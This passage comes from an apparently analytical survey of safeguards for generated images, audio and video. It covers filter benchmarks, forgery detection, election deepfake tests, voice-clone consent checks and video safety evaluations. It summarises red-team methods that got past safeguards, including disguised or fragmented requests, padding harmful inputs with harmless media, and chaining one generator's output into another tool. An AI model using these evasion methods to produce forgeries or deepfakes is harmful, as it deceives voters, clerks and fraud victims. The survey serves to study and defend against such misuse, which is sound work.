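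The researchers also compared images with text. They took 100 requests, removed the visual instructions and rewrote the rest as plain text. Five raters scored the text and image versions in separate sessions a week apart, and rated the images as more useful for all five harmful functions. The gap was widest for fabricated evidence and fake interfaces. Part of the gap is due to the study's design, because a paragraph listing the contents of a bank statement can hardly pass for the statement itself. Still, a rule that allows a chatbot to write that paragraph may be too permissive for an image of the statement.

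### What the filters miss

The detector test used 500 images that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones in similar formats, such as guides, forms and notices.

| Filter | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
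| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL with a general safety policy | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, checking conditions separately | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, checking conditions separately | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful images no more often than harmless ones, which isn't surprising given its narrow default policies. Llama Guard 4 caught three times as many harmful images when it also received the prompt, probably because the prompt often reveals a purpose that isn't visible in the image.

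The last two rows show the paper's own method. For each of the five functions, a model checks whether the image has the relevant content, whether that content would do real harm, and whether the presentation supports the harm. It also checks for context that neutralises the harm, such as a clear warning. The system flags the image if all three conditions hold for at least one function and no such context applies. The method averaged 1.57 model calls per image instead of one.

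The comparison favours the new method, because its conditions follow the benchmark's own definitions while the general policy covers only the ten risk domains. Finding no false alarms in 200 harmless images is also compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. The harmless images were everyday, educational and administrative, all made with GPT Image 2, so they didn't include satire or mock forgeries for staff training.

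### Can the person who receives a forgery tell?

A clerk who receives a forged invoice doesn't know that it was generated, unlike the company whose service made it. *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people and software recognise such images. It compares 600 fake notices, receipts, certificates, news pages, charts and similar images, made with GPT Image 2 in English and Chinese, with 450 real images of the same kinds.

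Twenty university students judged a mix of 100 fake and 100 real images. They recognised 60.2% of the fakes but also called 35.8% of the real images fake. The best commercial detector, Hive AI, caught 75.2% of the full set of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.9% of real images. At those rates, if an office received 10,000 documents, of which 100 were forged, Hive would catch 75 forgeries and flag 89 genuine documents, while a student would catch 60 forgeries and flag more than 3,500 genuine documents.

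General multimodal models did worse. Fifteen of them caught an average of 31.2% of the fakes, or 10.5% when Yang and colleagues held false positives to 5%. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, catching 69.5% of the fakes and flagging 4% of real images. When the models missed a fake, 66.1% of their explanations cited its structured layout as a sign that it was real, though a model's explanation may not be the true cause of its answer. The commercial models' detection rate was 11 percentage points lower for fakes that looked like photographs of a screen than for clean digital versions, perhaps because blur and glare seem to explain the flaws.

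These results come from a single generator, and they concern only whether an image is generated. That doesn't settle whether its claim is false, since a generated receipt can be accurate and a real photograph can mislead. The students were also looking for fakes, which people usually aren't. Hidden labels would give better evidence when they survive, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots don't look for the labels California now requires.

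### Election prompts, 2024 to 2026

Before the 2024 US election, researchers found that Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion accepted more than 85% of prompts for false election evidence, according to VOA's *Image-Based AI Tools Can Help Sow Mistrust in Elections, Report Finds*. In March of that year, CCDH (2024) ran 40 prompts on four tools and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. The lower figure doesn't show that the tools improved, because CCDH used a stricter measure. It counted an image only if at least two researchers agreed that it looked realistic and had no obvious errors, according to WHDH's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*. Midjourney produced disinformation in 65% of its runs, while ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every prompt about candidates, Verdict reported.

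The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six image generators in spring 2026 and again in October. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, described the method to Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers asked chatbots for 100 prompts that would produce convincing evidence for familiar conspiracy theories, such as stuffed ballot boxes. Most chatbots refused, but Grok wrote the prompts. The researchers then ran them on the image tools, and Norden said every tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. Without a rate, this result can't be compared with CCDH's 41%.

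*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one of the six companies showed real improvement in October. Two had made convincing fakes easier to create and the others had changed little, according to *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026). The table also draws on *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

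| Tool | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | At first, one version would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a "fictional" mark, but the fast version removed the mark on request. In October, the fast version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images in the spring. In October its images were more realistic and had only an invisible watermark |
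| Meta AI | Refused in April to make a fake executive order on mail voting, but made one in October with some garbled text |
| Runway | Drew a person tampering with mail ballots, but replaced the ballots with ordinary post |
| Grok | Wrote the prompts, and noted that its rules did not prohibit election disinformation |

Some of these changes could be due to chance, because a generator can respond differently to the same prompt. If Meta AI's tool refused the executive order prompt half the time, a refusal in April followed by a picture in October would happen a quarter of the time. OpenAI's change is less likely to be chance because ChatGPT consistently returned cartoons.

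Tests of single tools miss the risk that a forger will use whichever tool is most permissive at each stage. Runway's picture showed something else in place of the ballots, but when the researchers uploaded it to Gemini and asked for the ballots to be put back, Gemini did so. Runway's substitution therefore gave little protection.

OpenAI's improvement is also disputed. On 28 October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In OpenAI's September test, 0.35% of political prompts produced a forbidden image. The gap may largely reflect different definitions, since a picture can spread a false claim about a candidate without breaking OpenAI's rules. Brennan's examples mostly concern ballots and official documents,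 so ChatGPT may also have become more careful about those than about candidates.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) interviewed campaign professionals and concluded that company policies helped prevent harmful uses of AI in the previous election cycle, but that these norms are now breaking down. AI companies made joint promises about elections at the Munich Security Conference in 2024, but Norden told Hendrix that the website with the agreement seemed to have disappeared.

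### Satire, training material and design work

The main objection to refusing more of these requests is that many people have good reasons to make them. Banks train staff with mock forgeries, film crews need newspapers with invented headlines, and designers draw interfaces for products that don't exist yet. Politicians use generated images too. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes Andrew Cuomo's 2025 advertisement for his New York mayoral campaign, which showed him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. The scenes were obviously unreal, but a ban on realistic images of politicians would have blocked the advertisement.

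A better output filter can't fully solve this problem, because a mock bank statement in a designer's portfolio and one in a fraudulent loan application may be the same picture. The service has to judge the user's purpose from the request, and the user can lie. Neither *FVH-Bench* nor the Brennan Center's published findings include a refusal rate for harmless requests of this kind, so they don't show how much legitimate work a stricter policy would block.

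Refusing only part of a request does less harm to legitimate users than refusing all of it. A cartoon is enough for most satire, though not for a training exercise that depends on realism. For training and design, a fictional institution often works as well as a real one. ChatGPT, for example, proposed replacing the Department of Homeland Security with a "Department of Hypothetical Security". A service could allow realistic documents from invented institutions and refuse those that carry a real one's name or seal. This rule would still block some legitimate customers, such as a designer working for a real bank. The service would also need to check uploaded pictures, because otherwise a user could make the fictional version first and then upload it to change the name.

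### Have generated images changed beliefs or votes?

There is little evidence that AI-generated fakes have changed an election result. In 2024, false claims spread well without AI. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that Donald Trump repeatedly claimed illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote, and that more than half of Americans said in an October poll that noncitizen voting concerned them. The poll can't show how much of that concern Trump's claims caused, but the claims didn't need fake pictures to reach people. PolitiFact also cites a study that found AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes.

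People can also spread a fake image without believing it. After Hurricane Helene, a generated picture of a crying child holding a puppy got millions of views, even after people questioned its origin, according to OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024). Many who reacted to it were eager to criticise the government's disaster response, so the picture may have expressed an opinion they already held. Atlantic Council (2024) similarly found that people treated most deepfakes more like memes than credible evidence.

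However, what happened in 2024 is a weak guide to 2026. In Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026), Loreben Tuquero, who covers AI at PolitiFact, attributed AI's small role partly to its output generally not looking real enough. The students' results in *SynCred-Bench* suggest that this no longer holds for documents and screenshots.

Fakes can also reach voters through chatbots, which can make them seem more credible. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. This case doesn't show how many voters believed the claims. By 26 October, NewsGuard's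 tracker had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms, but not all of them were necessarily AI-generated. EconoTimes notes that the count doesn't measure how many voters saw the claims or changed their choices.

Measuring a fake's effect on votes would take a large experiment. Researchers would show the fake to a randomly chosen group and compare that group's voting intentions with those of a control group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point in an evenly divided electorate, they would need about 39,000 people in each group. A study of 2,000 people that found no effect could therefore have missed one big enough to decide a close race.

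Exaggerating the danger also does harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarm about AI and elections could reduce trust in democracy and lead to poor policy. If people become as suspicious as the students who rejected a third of the real images, politicians will find it easier to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Stricter generators also wouldn't prevent fakes made by simpler methods. AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI* gives the example of a manipulated video that made Nancy Pelosi seem drunk, which went viral in 2020 and required only ordinary editing software.

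The case for refusing to forge financial and identity records is stronger than the case for refusing political images in general. A forged invoice can work by fooling one clerk, whereas the effect of political images on voters is unproven, and a strict rule against them would block more legitimate speech.

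## What is different about generated speech and other audio?

The harm in generated audio can lie in the voice, the tone or a sound without words, so a safeguard that checks only a transcript will miss some of it. A scammer can use a clone of a daughter's voice to say "Mum, I've had an accident and I need money", which looks harmless in a transcript, and a recording of a scream has no transcript to check.

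Developers have nevertheless tested speech models mostly by the words in their answers. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a speech generator converted existing written tests to speech, GPT-4o answered, and a classifier judged a transcript of the answer. GPT-4o gave safe answers to 93% of spoken prompts and 95% of written ones, so its safety training in text had largely carried over to speech. OpenAI acknowledged that this method does not detect sound effects, background noise or a change of voice in the answer.

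### A test for voices and sounds

For *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) started from the published rules of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord. They used a language model to help extract enforceable rules and sort them into categories. Fifteen categories, such as fraud and hate, concern what is said. The others cover what a transcript leaves out: harmful sounds such as gunfire, the voices of public figures, and combinations such as a child's voice with sexual words.

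The AudioSafetyBench benchmark has 13,535 English clips. Its developers collected sound effects, cloned public figures' voices and had language models write lines for the cloned voices to speak. They kept an unsafe clip only if ordinary transcript moderation had let it through and three people agreed that it broke a rule. This selection makes transcript checks look worse than they would on ordinary audio. The benchmark also includes harmless clips that a crude filter might block, such as a siren in a film.

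The AudioGuard detector analyses each clip in two ways at once. One classifier works on the sound itself and scores it for harmful noises, children's voices and more than 6,000 public figures. Meanwhile, a speech recogniser transcribes the words and a small language model scores the text. Simple rules then combine the scores, for example:

block if child voice ≥ 0.5 and sexual content ≥ 0.5

A clip with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 breaks this rule. The same words in an adult's voice might score 0.1 and 0.7, which would not break it. An operator can change the rules without retraining anything, but accuracy depends heavily on the thresholds. Average accuracy on the benchmark was 87% with every threshold at 0.5, but only 36% at 0.1 and 40% at 0.9.

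The table compares AudioGuard with general audio models on the speech clips.

| System | Judged the words correctly | Judged both voice and words correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 94% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 | 93% | 36% |
| GPT-Audio | 85% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 82% | 25% |

The test in the second column put the general models at a disadvantage. They were told to name any celebrity they heard, and only an exact match counted, whereas AudioGuard had learned a fixed list of names. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, which it did in 98% of the cases where it should. If GPT-Audio had similar training, it lost marks for refusing as it was trained to.

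Some of the published figures also conflict. On clips made with the voice service ElevenLabs, AudioGuard scores 89% for voice and words together but only 79% for the voice alone, which is impossible, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. Kang and colleagues also report accuracy instead of separate recall and false positive rates, so an operator can't tell how many harmless clips the detector would block.

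Other work supports the narrower point that a model can understand the words and still ignore who is speaking. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tests whether voice assistants adapt when the speaker, tone or surroundings change what a good answer would be. *ParaBridge* (2026) gives seven examples in which a baseline model responded to the words alone, even when the speaker was a child. In one, a frightened speaker and an excited speaker asked the same question and got essentially the same answer. The examples were chosen for the paper, so they don't show how often this happens.

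For generators of sound effects, *TTA-Bench* (2025) counts even wordless sounds as toxic if they express aggression, discomfort or socially inappropriate behaviour, a definition broad enough to include much of a horror film's soundtrack.

Tone could also make false claims more convincing. OpenAI's red-teamers worried about this when they got GPT-4o to repeat misinformation with emotion. In an experiment with more than 3,800 people, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans. This result compares a synthetic voice with a human one, so it doesn't show whether hearing a claim is more persuasive than reading it.

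### Refusals and live conversation

A conventional speech generator reads out whatever text it receives. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) found that such generators never refused harmful text, whereas GPT-4o-mini-audio, which is built on a chat model, refused more than 80% of the sentences in one hate-speech dataset. A high refusal rate can also block legitimate uses, such as narrating a hateful character's lines in an audiobook.

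Speaking a prompt instead of typing it doesn't always weaken a model's safeguards. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to spoken prompts and Qwen2 to written ones, though both differences were small.

In a live conversation, the safeguard also has very little time. GPT-4o answered in 0.32 seconds on average, while AudioGuard needs about 1.4 seconds per clip, so waiting for its result would make the conversation sluggish. For GPT-Live, the model that has powered ChatGPT's voice feature since July 2026, OpenAI's system instead checks the audio during the conversation. It can steer the reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). A listener may still hear some harmful words before the system reacts.

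The card compares GPT-Live-1 with the previous voice model on two sets of prompts. One comes from recordings that users agreed to share, and the other is synthetic speech designed to cover difficult cases. The table shows the safety scores as percentages.

| Topic | Users' recordings, previous model | Users' recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, previous model | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
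|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 96% | 97% | 76% | 97% |
| Illicit behaviour | 74% | 97% | 63% | 97% |
| Mental health | 90% | 90% | 57% | 84% |
| Personal data | 96% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| Emotional reliance | 88% | 82% | 72% | 91% |
| Self-harm | 89% | 96% | 72% | 98% |
| Hate | – | – | 87% | 100% |
| Gore | – | – | 61% | 97% |

OpenAI built these tests around the previous model's weaknesses, so a new model that was no safer overall would probably also have scored higher. The drop on emotional reliance was not statistically significant.

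None of the scores covers the voice or tone of the answers. Red-teamers tested childlike voices, impersonation and speaker identification, and the card describes voice cloning as "policy-compliant by default", but it gives no failure rate. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for it.

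### Accents and dialects

A voice model can work less well for people with some accents, either because it misunderstands them or because it speaks their language or dialect badly. Researchers have paid more attention to misunderstanding. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found slightly but not significantly lower accuracy than with its own preset voices. The model's safety behaviour did not vary between voices.

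*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) describes a test in which cloned voices of three real speakers, with American, British and Indian accents, read 400 questions to several audio models. The patterns of bias closely matched those found with ordinary synthetic voices. Because each accent had only one speaker, the test can't fully separate the effect of an accent from that of an individual voice.

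Less is known about how well generators produce accents. *It's not a representation of me* (2025), a study of commercial voice services, found no earlier research on the question and notes that a poor accent could make speech harder to understand. In 2024, OpenAI's red-teamers heard GPT-4o speak other languages with a non-native accent, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) still warns of this for some languages. In September, OpenAI offered developers a broader choice of accents and dialects (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API*, 2026), but that doesn't show that native speakers would find the voices authentic.

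Automatic scores are a poor substitute for human listeners. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) measured the naturalness of their Turkish speech generator with a predictor trained on English, backed by the judgement of one native speaker.

Moderation is also weaker in some languages. Kang and colleagues trained AudioGuard's text classifier only on English. The training improved its results in all 17 languages they tested, but its combined score for precision and recall was lower in Hindi (0.56) than in English (0.86).

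### Proving consent to a cloned voice

The simplest safeguard against voice cloning is to offer only preset voices. OpenAI created GPT-4o's preset voices with voice actors. It also added a classifier that stops the audio if the voice changes, because GPT-4o occasionally copied the user's voice by accident during testing. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice, and 96% of its flags in English were correct. The other 4% interrupted conversations needlessly. GPT-Live also uses preset voices, but the July 2026 card has no equivalent figures for it. Developers who want a custom voice have to apply to OpenAI.

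A cloning service can't rely on preset voices, because its customers want to copy a particular voice. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six products lacked basic protection against unauthorised cloning. Those four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only required users to confirm, by ticking a box or similar, that they had the right to clone the voice. The testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

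NBC Miami reported that Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers easily got around this. Descript asked for a spoken consent statement, which was harder to fake. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study was small and relied partly on companies' own answers, which some didn't provide. The products may have changed since.

For a stronger check, the service asks the user to read a new sentence aloud and compares the voice with the uploaded recording. It converts each recording into a vector, called a voice embedding, and measures how similar the two vectors are, as the early Stable Diffusion filter did with pictures. It accepts the user if the similarity reaches a threshold.

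A higher threshold blocks more impostors but also rejects more legitimate users. *Enkidu* (2025) sets the threshold where the two error rates are equal, using pairs of recordings from the same speaker and from different speakers.

Saygili and colleagues describe a check in which the user has 15 minutes to read aloud a random sentence from a set of about three million. A speech recogniser checks the words, so an old recording of the person won't pass. At a threshold of 0.45, the speaker check accepted 0.45% of impostor pairs and rejected 0.5% of genuine ones.

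These rates come from only 13 speakers. The 0.45% corresponds to 11 of 2,460 impostor pairs. There were only 84 genuine pairs, so a single refusal would be 1.2% and the 0.5% must be an interpolation. Even if none of the 84 were refused, the true refusal rate could still be about 3.5%. Impostors who speak in their own voices are also the easiest to catch. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) found that a speaker check that almost never accepts ordinary impostors can still accept good clones.

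Saygili and colleagues' service requires the live check only for "professional" clones, which it trains on one to five minutes of speech. For an instant clone, which needs 3 to 30 seconds of speech, the user only has to state that the speaker consented. Professional clones are closer to the original voice (an average similarity of 0.77, versus 0.65 for instant clones), but an instant clone may be good enough for a short phone call. The company plans to extend live checks to instant clones.

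### Lists of protected voices

Services can also refuse to clone certain people's voices. ElevenLabs' "No-Go Voice" system blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. A list like this doesn't protect private people, such as the Consumer Reports employee or a scam victim's daughter.

Long lists also create false matches. Suppose a service compares each new voice with 500 protected voices and wrongly matches 0.45% of pairs, as in the Turkish test. If the errors are independent, the chance that an innocent customer matches at least one protected voice is:

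1 − (1 − 0.0045)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

To reduce this to 1%, the service would need an error rate of about 0.002% per comparison. That would require a much higher threshold, which would let more clones of protected people through.

*A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) tested for false matches by comparing voices with a list of professional actors. With a general-purpose encoder, 48.9% of real recordings of people who weren't on the list wrongly matched someone who was, and clones of their voices did so about as often. A second encoder reduced the rate for real recordings to 17.5%.

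Even some voices that a generator invented from a written description matched an actor, but the two encoders never flagged the same invented voice. A service could require both encoders to agree before it accuses anyone of cloning a voice, though it would probably miss more real clones.

None of these checks applies to someone who runs a cloning model on their own computer. *RVCBench* (2026) describes unauthorised cloning as cheap and easy to scale, and discusses a defence in which speakers add a faint disturbance to their recordings before publishing them. The disturbance is meant to stop a model from learning the voice, but it can't protect recordings that are already online.

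### How much fraud involves a cloned voice?

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited by the Consumer Federation of America (2026). This total includes scams that didn't use a cloned voice and leaves out losses that victims didn't report. The share that involved voice cloning can't be worked out from the total, and victims often can't tell whether a voice was cloned.

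Claims from security companies don't fill this gap. In Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), Rahul Sood of Pindrop, which sells fraud detection tools, said that the pace and believability of scams that imitate relatives had fundamentally changed. He may well be right, but this is an impression, and his company benefits from concern about such calls.

In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. Its complaint alleges that users can clone a voice from seconds of audio by doing little more than ticking a box, as Consumer Reports had found 16 months earlier. The complaint doesn't establish that Speechify's clones caused any particular share of the losses, but the case for verifying consent doesn't depend on that share, because a live check takes an honest customer only a minute or so.

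### Music

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted audio, blocked any output that contained music, and instructed the model not to sing during the trial of its voice feature. A company that sells a music generator can't block all music.

Testers can check for memorised recordings by comparing the output with the training data, though few developers do. They can also transcribe a generated song and compare its lyrics with known ones. Imitation of an artist is harder to measure. A speaker check might recognise a famous singer's voice, but many of these checks were trained on speech instead of singing, and they can't detect whether a song copies someone's style. The recent benchmarks AudioSafetyBench and TTA-Bench don't measure how often a music generator imitates a living artist or repeats protected lyrics. AudioSafetyBench consists of speech and sound effects, and TTA-Bench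 tests for bias and unpleasant sounds.

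## What is different about video?

A clip can be harmful even if each of its frames is harmless, because the harm can come from the order of events. The same frames can show a man returning a wallet or, played in reverse, taking it. Video generators also combine pictures with sound and often start from an uploaded photograph of a real person, so a filter has to assess what the parts mean together. Current safeguards handle both problems poorly. In one 2026 test, six well-known video services made harmful clips for 51% to 91% of openly harmful prompts.

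### Checking a clip frame by frame

The obvious way to check a clip is to run an image filter on its frames, but the filter's mistakes then add up. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of the 120 frames in a five-second clip is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰ ≈ 11%

If errors were independent, the filter could wrongly flag at most one in about 120,000 harmless frames to keep wrongly flagged clips to 0.1%. Real errors aren't independent, since a wrongly flagged frame usually has neighbours that look almost the same, so the true share of harmless clips wrongly flagged should lie between 0.1% and 11%. An operator could also block a clip only when two frames are flagged. With independent errors this cuts the 11% to 0.7%, but it lets through a forbidden picture that appears in only one frame.

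Checking fewer frames saves computing and reduces false alarms, but it also misses more harmful content. A service that checks one frame per second will miss something visible for half a second half the time. Even checking every frame separately can't find harm that comes only from how the frames change. For example, a strobe effect that could trigger an epileptic seizure consists of bright and dark frames that each look ordinary.

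Even short animations seem harder to moderate than still pictures. OpenAI added animated GIFs to its image generator with Images 2.6 in November 2026, and its moderation of them reached a recall of 77.7%. OpenAI's published results for still pictures in Images 2.5 imply a recall of roughly 95%. If the two figures are comparable, the filters missed harmful animations more than four times as often as harmful still pictures. GIFs have no sound, so full video should be even harder to moderate.

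### Tests with text prompts

T2VSafetyBench (Miao and colleagues, 2024) adapted the image benchmarks to video. Most of its 14 categories are familiar, such as gore and pornography, but three cover harm that develops over time. It uses only text prompts. So does the video part of *VMDT*, a broader benchmark by Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025). Its 780 prompts cover 13 categories, including physical harm from flashing lights. Some prompts ask for harmful content directly and others disguise the request. The table shows how seven generators responded.

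| Generator | Weights | Direct requests refused | Harmful clip, direct request | Harmful clip, disguised request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | Open | 0% | 34% | 14% |
| CogVideoX-5B | Open | 0% | 45% | 26% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | Open | 0% | 46% | 21% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | Open | 0% | 46% | 19% |
| Luma | Closed | 42% | 19% | 14% |
| Pika | Closed | 5% | 52% | 28% |
| Nova Reel | Closed | 81% | 8% | 11% |

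Amazon's Nova Reel did best because it refused more requests (two of the researchers work at Amazon). It accepted 19% of direct requests and made a harmful clip for 8% of all direct requests, so about 42% of the requests it accepted led to a harmful clip, a similar share to the open models. Most models made fewer harmful clips when requests were disguised, but Potter and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to understand what was being requested.

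In VMDT, GPT-4o judged each clip from ten frames and agreed with human annotators 86% of the time. That is respectable for nudity or blood, but ten frames from a clip of several seconds can't show a rapid flicker, so VMDT's results for flashing lights deserve little weight.

Potter and colleagues also found that video generators favoured men, white people and the young more than image generators did. The imbalance was greatest for age. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means balance, scores for older people ranged from −0.88 to −0.69 on prompts about social stereotypes. Memorisation of training clips was generally weak.

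### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Many people make videos by uploading a picture and describing what should happen next. For example, someone could upload a picture of two presidential candidates and ask the service to make them hug. Neither the picture nor the sentence breaks a rule, but the result is fake footage of what looks like a real event. For *SafeGen-Bench*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 392 such pairs in ten categories. They searched photographs and video stills for suitable opening frames, had a GPT model write what should happen next, and corrected the results by hand. Where a scene needed two people, they sometimes pasted figures from separate photographs onto one background.

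GPT-4o then scored the clips for harm. The three open models averaged between 31.0 and 44.5, while the two commercial ones, Runway's Gen-3 Turbo and Kling 1.0, averaged 17.1 and 24.7. Runway's model was the safest but also scored lowest for quality and following the prompt, so it may have seemed safer partly because it was less able to produce what the prompts asked for. Both commercial models are also old versions.

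The results for filters are more useful. Ma and colleagues gave the prompts to Llama Guard and the opening frames to LlavaGuard, and report a failure rate of 80% across seven of the ten categories. Llama Guard stopped 35% of the self-harm prompts, but only 9% after the researchers translated them into Chinese. It stopped none of the misinformation prompts in either language. This isn't surprising, since neither filter received the whole request. But in at least one pair, the text is harmful by itself. The prompt has hands pick up a knife "to stab themselves", which a text filter should catch.

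*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to generators that also accept sound and video. Its 11,024 requests cover all 11 ways of combining two or more of text, image, audio and video. In 1,450 of the requests, every part is harmless alone. Another 7,224 mix harmful and harmless parts, and in the remaining 2,350 every part is harmful. Some requests also hide their purpose, for instance by splitting an event into harmless fragments that form something harmful when put in order.

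Jiang's team first had three AI models judge the clips, but all three agreed on only 62% of them and missed harm that depended on picture and sound together. Three human experts therefore labelled all 32,592 clips, and all three agreed on 96%. This makes Multi2AV-Safety the most trustworthy of these benchmarks, and is a reason for caution about the others, which rely on a single model applied to still frames.

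The open models made the intended harmful clip for 73% (MiniMax-H3), 79% (daVinci-MagiHuman) and 92% (LTX-2) of their test requests. ByteDance's commercial service, Seedance 2.0, did so for 34%. If the open models returned a clip every time, the published totals imply that Seedance refused about 39% of requests and that about 56% of the clips it returned were harmful. As with Nova Reel, most of Seedance's protection seems to come from refusing requests.

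Seedance was much easier to misuse with text than without it. Input combinations that included text produced harmful clips for 36% to 66% of requests, while combinations of uploaded media alone did so for 6% to 21%. LTX-2 made harmful clips from over 90% of the same text-free requests, so the uploads contained enough information to produce them. Seedance's operators probably screen uploads more strictly than text, though these results can't confirm it.

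Disguising a request by splitting an event into fragments raised Seedance's rate of harmful clips from 31% to 42% but lowered LTX-2's from 96% to 88%. That makes sense if a disguise mainly helps a request get past a filter and otherwise makes it harder for the model to follow.

### Can a filter judge the combination?

A filter that receives every input can still miss the harmful one. When Jiang and colleagues kept the harmful part of a request fixed and added harmless media around it, the share of requests that GuardReasoner-Omni, a filter for all four media, flagged as harmful fell from 73% to 56%. An attacker could exploit this by padding a request with harmless material.

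To counter this, the researchers trained their own filter, PerceptGuard, on how the risk of a whole request should relate to the risk of its parts. Where only the combination is harmful, training penalises the filter unless:

risk of whole ≥ highest risk of any part + 0.2

If a photograph scores 0.1 and a sentence 0.2, the pair should score at least 0.4. Other penalties stop harmless additions from lowering the score of a harmful part, and stop the filter from overestimating the risk of harmless combinations. PerceptGuard is also trained to output an explanation of its judgements and the type of attack, although the explanation can be skipped in use to save time.

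PerceptGuard caught 86% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 8.6% of the 550 harmless ones, while GuardReasoner-Omni caught 72% and wrongly flagged 24%. PerceptGuard had an advantage, because its developers also built the benchmark and trained the filter on the same kinds of risk. A false positive rate of 8.6% would be too high for a popular service, unless the harmless requests in the test looked unusually suspicious.

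### Are commercial services safer?

Pika had the worst overall rate of harmful clips in VMDT, and some of the best-known services do badly on plain requests. In *TrajShield*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 700 T2VSafetyBench prompts, 50 per category, on six services. The table compares Google's Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Kling 2.1, from the Chinese company Kuaishou. The last three rows are the categories for harm that develops over time.

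| Category | Veo 3.1 | Kling 2.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 categories | 70% | 51% | 91% |
| Pornography | 44% | 88% | 96% |
| Violence | 88% | 56% | 92% |
| Public figures | 84% | 16% | 92% |
| Copyright | 12% | 12% | 74% |
| Sequential action | 66% | 28% | 92% |
| Dynamic variation | 70% | 20% | 98% |
| Coherent contextual | 70% | 42% | 98% |

Veo and Kling are each safer in different categories. Veo made half as many pornographic clips as Kling but depicted public figures more often than Kling, which rarely did. With 50 prompts per category, these gaps are too large to be chance. They may reflect different priorities at the two companies or different laws in their home countries.

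I would be cautious about treating Kling's low scores for harm over time as evidence of safety. A model fails these tests only if it shows several events in the right order, and an older model may get the order wrong. But Kling produced gore, which doesn't require a sequence of events, for 92% of prompts.

### Sora 2 and consent to a likeness

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a video generator that adds dialogue and sound effects, and an app for sharing the videos. At launch on 30 September 2025, people could opt in to the use of their own likeness through a feature called cameo. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says that the service blocked videos of other real people, didn't support text requests for public figures, restricted uploads of photographs with realistic people, and didn't allow video uploads.

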